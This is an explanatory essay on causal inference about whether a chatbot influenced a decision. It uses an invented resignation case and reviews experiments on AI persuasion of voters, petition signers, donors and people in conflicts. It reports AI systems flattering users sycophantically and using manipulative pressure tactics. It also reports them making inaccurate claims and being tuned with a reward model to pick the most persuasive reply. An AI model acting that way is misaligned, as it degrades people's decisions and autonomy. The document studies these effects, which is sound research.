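# How to Establish That a Conversational AI Influenced a Person's Decision

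## What it means to say that a conversation caused a decision

People consult chatbots about work, money, illness and relationships, and then make decisions. When a decision turns out badly, relatives, regulators and courts want to know whether the conversation caused it. This is a question for causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what difference an event made. It is also a question for philosophy and law, which both examine how the influence worked and who is responsible for it.

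An invented case introduces most of the ideas. Petra keeps the accounts at a furniture company. For five evenings she talks to an AI assistant about the manager who ignores her and an appraisal she thinks is unfair. The assistant responds warmly, agrees that she deserves better, and helps her list what she would want from a new employer. On Friday she hands in her notice. Her sister reads the chat log and is sure the assistant caused her to resign. Petra answers that she had been thinking of leaving since the spring.

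The sisters disagree about what Petra would have done that week with the same manager but without the chats. This is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person if the conversation had been different or had not taken place. The chats caused Petra's resignation if she would have stayed without them, but not if she would have resigned that Friday anyway, even if the AI appears to urge her to quit throughout the log.

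### One person, two outcomes

The usual formal version comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives a compact account of it. Every person has two potential outcomes, one under the exposure and one under the comparison. Write 1 for resigning within the month and 0 for staying. The effect of the chats on Petra is then

Y(chats) − Y(no chats).

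Petra's first term is 1, since she chatted and resigned. If the second term is 0, the effect is 1 and the chats made the difference; if it is 1, the effect is 0 and they did not. Nobody can observe the second term, because Petra lived through only the week with the chats. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have lived only one more year with the new surgery, but neither she nor her doctors ever learn that.

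The problem hardly matters for some objects, such as the light switch in Holland's example, which you can flick on and then off to see both outcomes. This works only if the room responds the same way at different times and the first flick has no lasting effect. Neither condition holds for Petra, since by a later week without chats she would already have read the replies. Laboratory scientists can instead prepare two specimens so alike that one can stand in for the other, but there is no second Petra with the same manager and the same savings. A developer could rerun the assistant's half of the conversation a thousand times, but not Petra's half, which contains the decision.

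Statistics can instead give an answer about many people. If a coin flip decides which of two thousand discontented office workers talk to the assistant, the two groups will differ only by chance in everything else. The workers who don't talk to it then show, on average, what would have happened to the others without the chats. The average treatment effect is the difference in mean outcome between people assigned to the exposure and people assigned to the comparison. If 12 in every 100 workers resign with the chats and 10 in every 100 resign without them, the effect is two extra resignations per hundred workers.

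We can't tell from that figure whether the chatbot affected Petra's decision. The figure would be the same if the chatbot's replies caused two people in a hundred to resign and affected nobody else, or if they caused seven to resign and kept five in their jobs. Holland warns that where effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". We need further assumptions to get from the average to the probability of necessity, which is the chance that someone like Petra would not have resigned without the chats.

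Lawyers and epidemiologists call the two levels general and specific causation. General causation concerns whether an exposure can cause a kind of outcome, and specific causation concerns whether it caused this outcome in this person. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a guide for American judges, write that epidemiology addresses the general question. If the chats caused Petra's resignation, then chats can cause resignations, but showing that they can does not show that they caused hers.

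### Why chatbot users are a misleading sample

Without random assignment, comparing people who discussed their jobs with a chatbot to people who did not can overstate the chatbot's effect, because contented workers are less likely to have such conversations and less likely to resign. Suppose 12 per cent of the chatbot users resign and 4 per cent of the others do. If 10 per cent of the chatbot users would have resigned anyway, the conversations account for two points of the eight-point gap, and the other six come from differences that already existed between the groups.

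Holland expresses this as an identity in which the raw difference equals the effect plus the gap between how the two groups would have fared without the exposure. His derivation assumes the same effect for everyone. Where effects vary, the first part is the average effect among those who chatted. Confounding distorts the comparison through the second part, the gap between the groups. A confounder is a third factor, such as prior distress, that affects both chatbot use and the outcome. Collecting more data does not shrink this gap, so a survey of ten million users would estimate the same misleading eight points more precisely.

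Reverse causation, in which the decision causes the conversation, can produce the same pattern. Some people make up their minds first and then open the chatbot to draft the letter. The dates in a log help a little. If Petra's first message asks how to word a resignation, her sister's theory is harder to defend. If she doesn't ask until Thursday, she may still have decided before the conversation began, because people often decide well before they tell anyone, including a chatbot.

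### Compared with what?

The comparison condition is what the untreated group gets instead of the chats. So far it has been "no chats", but there are other choices. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and this matters a great deal for conversations. Whether the chats caused Petra's decision can depend on which of four comparison conditions is used.

| Comparison condition | What Petra would have done (invented) | What the effect measures |
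|---|---|---|
| No chat | Grumbled to her sister and stayed | Everything the chats brought with them, including five evenings spent thinking about work |
| A web search | Read similar advice on a forum and resigned | What conversation adds to information |
| A friend's advice | Resigned with the friend's blessing | How a chatbot's counsel differs from a person's |
| The same chatbot with safer replies | Found another job first, then resigned | What these particular replies contributed |

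The conversation caused Petra's resignation if the alternative was no chat, but it made no difference if the alternative was a friend's advice. Both statements are true, and two people can argue for a long time without noticing that they are making different comparisons. The last row is probably the most useful for judging a developer, because the developer determines how the AI replies but not whether Petra has a friend to call.

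The estimated effect of a conversation can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked employed adults to set three career goals. One group did so with a chatbot coach, one after answering written questions on much the same topics, and one with no help. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with the chatbot, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. The chatbot's advantage over no help was 0.33 standard deviations, a modest effect that chance would not easily produce. Its advantage over the questionnaire was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same trial could therefore be cited to claim that AI coaching works or that it does no better than a questionnaire.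 The questionnaire's advantage over no help was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that reflection produced the benefit, though the exploratory analyses suggest it did.

### Belief, intention, action, timing

"Influenced her decision" can also mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. The chats might change what Petra believes, for instance by convincing her that her pay is below the market rate. They might change what she intends, so that she now plans to leave. They might change what she does. Or, if she was always going to resign, they might change only when or how she does it, so that she leaves in October instead of January, or walks out without working her notice.

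A change in belief and a change in action can each occur without the other. Petra may come to believe she is underpaid and do nothing about it for ten years. She may also resign without changing her beliefs, because a chatbot drafted the letter in ten seconds and removed the chore that was holding her back.

The closest real study to Petra's week measured commitment to career plans, which is close to intention. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which participants spent four days on career reflection exercises, either in conversation with an agent running on GPT-4o or in a static journaling page. The trial ran first with students and then with a national online sample, and the people who talked to the agent ended it less committed to their plans. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the conversations shifted an attitude,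 but it does not establish how many resignations would follow from such a shift.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, chatting with another participant, or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as far more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with the human and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. Part of the explanation may be that when the chatbot and human advisers named a sum, they named nearly the same one. The result does not rule out that chatbots can change how much people donate, but it shows that a rating of how convincing advice was is a poor surrogate outcome,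 meaning an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters.

Asking people whether they followed the advice gets closer to measuring action, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that after twenty-minute conversations people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships. Petra could truthfully report the same even if the assistant had only endorsed a plan she already had. Such endorsement is common. In the donation experiment, 87 per cent of the chatbot advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones.

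The researcher needs to decide how to handle timing before collecting any data. If the chats moved Petra's resignation from January to the previous October, a study that counts resignations by the end of October records an effect of 1, and a study that counts them by the end of January records 0. Both results are correct, but the difference could still be serious for Petra, since three months without pay may be the harm her sister has in mind.

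### Influence is not yet manipulation

If the chats did cause Petra's resignation, they could have done so in different ways. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, adapting a division from work on informed consent in medicine to text from AI models. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when the assistant adds up Petra's savings correctly and shows that they would last nine months. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. For example, Petra has mentioned that she dreads turning forty in the same job, and the replies return to that dread whenever she wavers. Deception is manipulation that plants a false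 belief, for example by inventing a statistic that most people who quit earn more within a month.

Coercion uses threats or incentives that a person cannot reasonably resist. El-Sayed and colleagues place it outside persuasion, along with exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. In 2024 they considered both largely hypothetical for AI.

In each of these versions, Petra resigns on Friday and would otherwise have stayed. The causal effect is the same each time, so an experiment that only counts resignations cannot distinguish the influence of honest arithmetic from that of a made-up statistic. An experiment that varies the reasons can help distinguish them. *Tailored to you* cites work by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well AI systems justified their moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This suggests that the reasons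 people were given influenced them at least partly.

Whether manipulation requires an effect depends on the definition. The draft wording of the EU's AI Act that El-Sayed and colleagues quote requires the technique to lead to a decision the person "would not have otherwise taken" and to actual or likely significant harm. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, finds the same counterfactual in older uses of the word, as when a doctor tricks a patient into a procedure the patient would have refused. El-Sayed and colleagues' own definition requires only that the output be likely to convince by improper means. On their account, a failed attempt still does process harm, an injury to the person's autonomy, even if no outcome harm follows. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, accordingly measure how often a model produces manipulative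 cues (propensity) separately from how far people change (efficacy).

Philosophers agree less about what manipulation is than the definitions suggest. El-Sayed and colleagues draw on *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence that is intentional and aimed at weak points in a person's decision-making. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) collects counterexamples. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss while they are happening, yet most people still call them manipulative. Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery can explain guilt trips, which trick someone into misplaced or excessive guilt, but they have trouble explaining nagging and peer pressure. Accounts that treat it as pressure explain nagging and peer pressure well but do little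 to explain a quiet lie. Some philosophers have concluded that no single definition will cover every case.

If manipulation has to be intentional, as Susser and colleagues hold, a language model may be incapable of it. One reply is that software can manipulate in a looser sense. Another, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is that manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the influence shows them real reasons, which a system could do without any plan. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues describes the output and its likely effect, so it doesn't depend on intent. That seems the sensible choice for testing, since a tester can examine a reply more easily than an intention.

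Separating reasoned persuasion from manipulation in a real log is still hard. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two usually come mixed, as when a fitness coach cites sound research and also shames the client's body. The person being influenced may also fail to recognize manipulation. In the donation experiment, the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was, although El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy among the features that help a model build trust it could misuse. Manipulation also doesn't by itself establish a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone claiming a loss of autonomy has to test for it.

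### Causing is not yet being responsible

Petra's resignation has many causes in the counterfactual sense. She would have stayed if her appraisal had been fair. Suppose she would also have stayed if she had never talked to the chatbot. Then the appraisal and the chats both caused her resignation. Causation in this sense is not a fixed total to be divided between them, so showing that the manager influenced her decision does not show that the chatbot didn't, or vice versa.

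Something can cause a decision without being at fault for it. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded, by good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. The persuasion caused the harm, but everyone involved may have done nothing wrong. The but-for test, the legal version of the counterfactual, addresses only causation. Responsibility also depends on what the developer could foresee, what care it owed to users, and how far the decision remained Petra's own. Krook notes that it is difficult to hold an AI itself responsible where criminal law requires intent, so in practice the question is whether the people and companies behind it are responsible.

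### What each kind of evidence can address

Randomised experiments can establish general causation and estimate an average treatment effect for the comparison and outcome the researchers chose. Researchers cannot ethically use them to study the worst outcomes. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) makes a similar point about toxic substances: apart from trials of medicines with expected benefits, epidemiologists have to observe exposures instead of assigning them. Observational studies of people who already use chatbots can cover rare and serious harm, but they are vulnerable to confounding and reverse causation. A chat log shows which replies came before the decision and whether they were honest, but not what the person would have decided otherwise. Tests of a model's outputs show what kind of influence it attempts, but they cannot show any effect unless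 people take part. To establish specific causation, an investigator has to combine several of these kinds of evidence and defend the assumptions that connect them.

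## Randomised experiments on beliefs and intentions

Most randomised experiments with chatbots measure what people believe or intend rather than what they later do. Collecting ratings from thousands of people is cheap, whereas tracking decisions such as resigning from a job is slow and expensive. These experiments are the best evidence that a conversation with an AI can change someone's mind.

### How the experiments work

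Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant like Petra's makes office workers keener to leave. She recruits two thousand of them and asks each to rate the statement "I would be better off in another job" from 0 to 100. She then randomly assigns each worker to talk to the assistant about either work or gardening. Everyone rates the statement again after the conversation, and once more a month later so that she can see how much of any change has lasted.

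Say the average rises from 50 to 58 in the first group and from 50 to 52 in the second. The effect of the work chats is 6 points, not 8, because the gardening group shows that ratings would have risen by 2 anyway, perhaps because the survey got people thinking about their jobs. Comparing the two final averages would be a fair test even without the first rating. Researchers collect it because people's starting views differ far more than one chat can move them, and adjusting for those differences makes the estimate more precise. They usually fit an equation such as

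final rating = a + b × (1 for a work chat, 0 for a gardening chat) + c × first rating

and report b as the average treatment effect.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Across the experiments, 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the persuasive conditions raised agreement with those positions by 9.4 points out of 100, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

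Because chance decided who heard the argument, confounding and reverse causation can't explain these shifts.

### What random assignment leaves open

Participants who have just heard the case for a policy may guess the study's aim and shift their answers slightly to oblige. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because only the treated group has heard the case. In the experiments on voters described below, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge could also have made some of them resist, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Comparing two persuasive chats that follow different instructions is safer, since participants in both groups can guess the same aim. A later follow-up also helps, although some people will remember their last answer and try to be consistent.

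The experiments also differ from ordinary life because participants are paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect the fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Money therefore doesn't explain all of their interest, although they had signed up for a survey. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that in a real campaign people can avoid a chatbot, and many other messages compete with it. The experiments estimate how a conversation affects the people who have it, but they don't measure how many people would choose to have one.

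Dropout can undo the randomisation. If treated people who dislike the argument leave before the second rating, those who remain are more receptive to it, and the two groups are no longer comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants after assignment, and there were some signs that the losses differed between conditions. They reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

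Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. In the American voter experiment, about 34 per cent remained after 41 days. Fading therefore matters less when someone resigns on the evening of the chat than when they vote six weeks later, with roughly a third of the effect left.

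### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates in real elections. In the American experiment, held in the weeks before the 2024 election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Preferences moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, note that this exceeds the average effect of political advertising.

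Another reviewer worried that a drop from 100 to 98 in a committed supporter's rating doesn't matter. The researchers had also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a chat with the pro-Harris AI than after a chat with the pro-Trump one. Because the comparison group talked to an AI arguing for the other side, this figure combines the effects of both AIs. Compared with people's own answers before the chat, Harris's share rose 2.1 points with the pro-Harris AI, and Trump's rose 1.4 points with the pro-Trump AI. These before-and-after figures aren't compared with a neutral group, so they would include any changes unrelated to the AI's arguments.

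The effects were much larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chats led about 10 per cent of people who initially opposed a candidate to say they would vote for that candidate. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, support shifted by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in country, party system and design, so none of these figures alone measures the persuasive power of AI.

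All of these results are self-reported. Lin and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study before election day to avoid influencing real votes. A shift in attitude is also a poor predictor of a change in action.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions to see which of these mattered. The table gives their main estimates.

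| What changed | Change in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, in two open models | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

The first row needs care because the study randomised which model each person talked to, but not the models' sizes. Larger commercial models also differ in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers gave one set of open models identical post-training. Among those, ten times the computing power added 1.8 points. The companies' own models showed no reliable trend, and the newer GPT-4o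 was more persuasive than models thought to be considerably larger.

The extra training for persuasion used a second model, called a reward model, trained on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Developers of smaller models could therefore also build a persuasive chatbot.

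Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. Some versions of the chatbot had a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, but no method of using this information added more than a point to the chatbot's effect.

It is less clear how much the conversation itself contributes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found persuasive effects of 2.5 to 4 percentage points but no clear advantage for interactive chats over a single generic message. That study was much smaller and could have missed a difference of a few points. I would give the larger study more weight, but the advantage of conversation probably depends on what the chatbot does with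 its extra turns.

### Changing the instructions to find the mechanism

A randomised experiment can show that a conversation changed people's minds without showing which part of it did so. Transcript features that go with large shifts may not have caused them, because each participant helps to write their own transcript. A curious person asks for evidence, receives more of it, and may have been readier to change their mind from the start. Random assignment does not make the fact-heavy chats within the treated group comparable to the others, so comparisons between them are confounded.

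Researchers can avoid this by randomising the chatbot's instructions, so that curious participants are about equally common under each. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and a plain order to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain order. Appeals to moral values produced a smaller shift than the plain order.

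This shows that the instruction worked, but not fully that the facts persuaded people, because an instruction can change the length and tone of replies as well as their content. To test the role of facts more directly, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and compared the averages under the eight instructions. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to make the AI more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95 per cent interval is 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect.

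Lin and colleagues faced the same problem. The first version of their paper relied on correlations between the AI's strategies and its success, and a reviewer objected that these could not show what caused the persuasion. The team responded with the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which some participants talked to an AI instructed not to use a particular strategy. Forbidding facts and evidence made the AI significantly less persuasive in both countries.

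The same experiments show how a correlation can mislead. In the American data, replies that addressed a person's specific concerns were strongly associated with persuasion. But when the researchers told the AI in Poland not to personalise, it persuaded people just as well. The American correlation may therefore reflect something else, such as more engaged participants giving the AI more to respond to. Lin and colleagues caution that personalisation might have mattered in the American election but not in the Polish one, where it wasn't strongly correlated with persuasion.

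This kind of experiment can isolate the effect of one factor only if the AI's instructions change nothing else. A third reviewer noticed that the instruction to avoid facts also banned rationality, critical thinking and "reason-based persuasion strategies", and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The AI mostly told stories instead. The result shows that evidence and reasoning together made a difference, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

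Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test whether this explained the lead, the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6), so the lead depended on how much the AI could write and how fast. The experiment changed length and speed together, and a shorter reply has less room for facts, stories and flattery alike, so it doesn't establish that facts produced the lead.

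If facts persuade, it matters whether they are true. In the 2025 study, a second AI model rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when the chatbots were told to use facts. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62 per cent under those instructions, compared with 78 per cent under others. False claims may be especially convincing, or a chatbot asked for 25 facts may just run out of good ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests the second explanation is possible and warns against concluding that falsehoods persuade better.

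In one part of the study, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to reveal much about the effect of lying. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This is also consistent with false claims adding nothing to persuasion, but it is again a correlation.

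Evidence had also seemed important in earlier work on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI weakened such beliefs even in people who seemed firmly committed to them. According to Lin and colleagues, the effects were about as large as those in Canada and Poland, and a 2025 follow-up attributed them to the facts and evidence that the AI presented. The result was surprising because many psychologists have long held that people resist facts that threaten their existing commitments. It does not show that AI conversations generally lead people towards the truth, since other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

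### Flattery and willingness to apologise

In the political experiments, the AI was instructed to persuade. Petra's assistant had no such instructions, but it may have influenced her just by agreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this more ordinary kind of influence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much.

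In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. Half got a model that affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got a model that did not. Afterwards, people in the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people in the second. They were also 0.49 points, or about 10 per cent, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

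Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts and a single written reply. Willingness to repair fell more in these, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. People may hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so I would treat the smaller drop in the earlier experiment as the better guide to real conversations.

None of the three experiments had a neutral group. The 0.49-point gap could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The comparison is still useful for judging a developer, but it doesn't show whether a flattered user ends up worse off than someone who never used the chatbot.

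The best-known criticism of this work concerns a comparison that Cheng and colleagues made before the experiments. They compared 11 AI models with human advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often. Much of the human advice came from Reddit, a discussion website, and Maier and colleagues object that arguing is the norm there. One set of posts came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers picked only posts where the community had said yes. The human approval rate for these posts was therefore zero by design, while the models approved in 51 per cent of cases.

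The objection is fair, but it applies to the claim about how much more AI flatters than people do, not to the effect of flattery in the live experiment, which randomly assigned participants to one of two models. The claim about frequency also has some support. Cheng and colleagues report similar results when they use paid online raters instead of Reddit, and in Maier and colleagues' own experiment the chatbot affirmed people far more often than human advisers did under matched conditions.

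Experiments that use a single conversation may also miss the effects of repeated use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five follow-up experiments on 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks, and concludes that flattering AI changes how users approach their closest relationships. The three-week experiment is closer to Petra's situation, since she talked to the assistant on five evenings.

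### Do people follow the reasons or the adviser?

The experiments on facts suggest that people respond to the content of an argument, but work on moral advice complicates this. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants judged everyday moral dilemmas before and after advice from a language model. In one study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation.

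Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. If participants had been relying on the reasons, removing the reasons should have weakened the effect. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as the particular answer seems good enough.

Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the AI persuaded them just as much, and its past performance made no difference to its influence. This influence therefore isn't deference to a trusted authority in the usual sense. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People thought better of the supposed human, but flattery affected their judgement just as much under either label.

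The two sets of findings may be compatible. A voter often lacks facts about a policy that a chatbot can supply, whereas someone facing an everyday moral dilemma may already have most of the relevant facts and want only a verdict. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference. Still, sound arguments in a chat log are weak evidence that a person was rationally persuaded, because the same person might have accepted the recommendation without the arguments.

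## Randomised experiments on actions

To measure an effect on action, a researcher needs an action that people can take during the study, that she can verify, and that will not seriously harm them if they regret it. The main experiments on chatbots and behaviour have therefore used petition signatures and small donations rather than decisions such as resigning from a job.

### Signing real petitions

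In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and pig welfare. Most people then chatted with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group, about a fifth of the sample, chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

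Everyone could then sign. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The persuasive chats raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The 2026 experiment also used some new petitions and new persuasive strategies, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive. One set of instructions, to argue from facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments. Its effect rose from about 12 points to about 16, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

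The persuasive chats had less effect on actions that required more money or effort. In the 2025 experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate some of it to the campaign. The chats raised the average donation by 8p. Participants could also raise money by clicking up to 100 times in a dull task, and the chats increased the average by 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

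The control group's chats did not mention the petition, so the effect combines the AI's skill with everything else in the persuasive chats, including news of the campaign and a direct request to sign. A leaflet might have produced some of this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that the AI's effects were similar or larger. But those experiments varied a great deal, so the review is not a fair comparison between the AI and a canvasser.

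Recording a signature rules out lies and faulty memory, but someone who guesses the study's aim can still oblige the researchers by signing.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

The persuasive chats also raised people's support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the 2026 experiment, but the chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions of the persuasive chat (five models, each with three kinds of instruction). Across these versions, the effect on support had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05). Across the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

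These correlations rest on only 15 and 8 data points. By the standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 2025 figure and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the 2026 one. Random error in the estimates for each version also tends to pull a correlation towards zero. So although the experiments found no link between changing minds and collecting signatures, a fairly strong positive one is still possible.

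The results for factual arguments are stronger evidence of a difference. In the 2026 experiment, instructions to use facts about the issue were among the most effective at changing opinions, as in earlier work on beliefs. Yet they produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points, though this is still a large effect. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from an AI that could choose freely among all the strategies. Versions of the chat in which people said they learned more had larger effects on support (r = 0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026) but not on signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

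A possible explanation is that the AI changed some people's opinions and led different people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by their initial views and found that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who did.

On a support scale from 1 to 7, one participant might move from 2 to 4, a large change of opinion, but still not care enough to sign. Another might start at 6 and stay there, but sign because the AI asked and made it seem worth two minutes. A study of actions would miss the AI's effect on the first participant, and a study of attitudes would miss its effect on the second. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

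The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. They checked whether supporters' opinions had stayed the same only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

If this explanation is right, the chats could have led Petra to write her resignation letter without lowering her opinion of her job. She had been thinking of leaving since the spring, so she resembles the participant who starts at 6. Her sister might find that Petra thought no worse of her job after the five evenings than before them, but that would not show that the chats had no effect. It is unclear whether the effect of seven minutes of mobilising on signing would extend to resigning, which has far greater consequences.

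The 2026 experiment is also relevant to manipulation. Some of its strategies seem fairly innocent, such as helping people plan when and how to act. Others put more pressure on people. One led them through growing commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, and another had them imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. Planning raised signing by 21.2 points and the growing commitments raised it by 20.6, so counting signatures, like counting resignations, can't distinguish reasoning from pressure.

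### Competing with professional fundraisers

The contest between AI and elite debaters was part of a larger project in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with an audience of 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured agreement with policy positions on a 100-point scale. The table compares each group of human persuaders with a neutral chat and with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
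|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

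The fourth experiment measured an action. Each participant had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. A control group had a neutral chat with an AI.

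Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7p, with a 95 per cent interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

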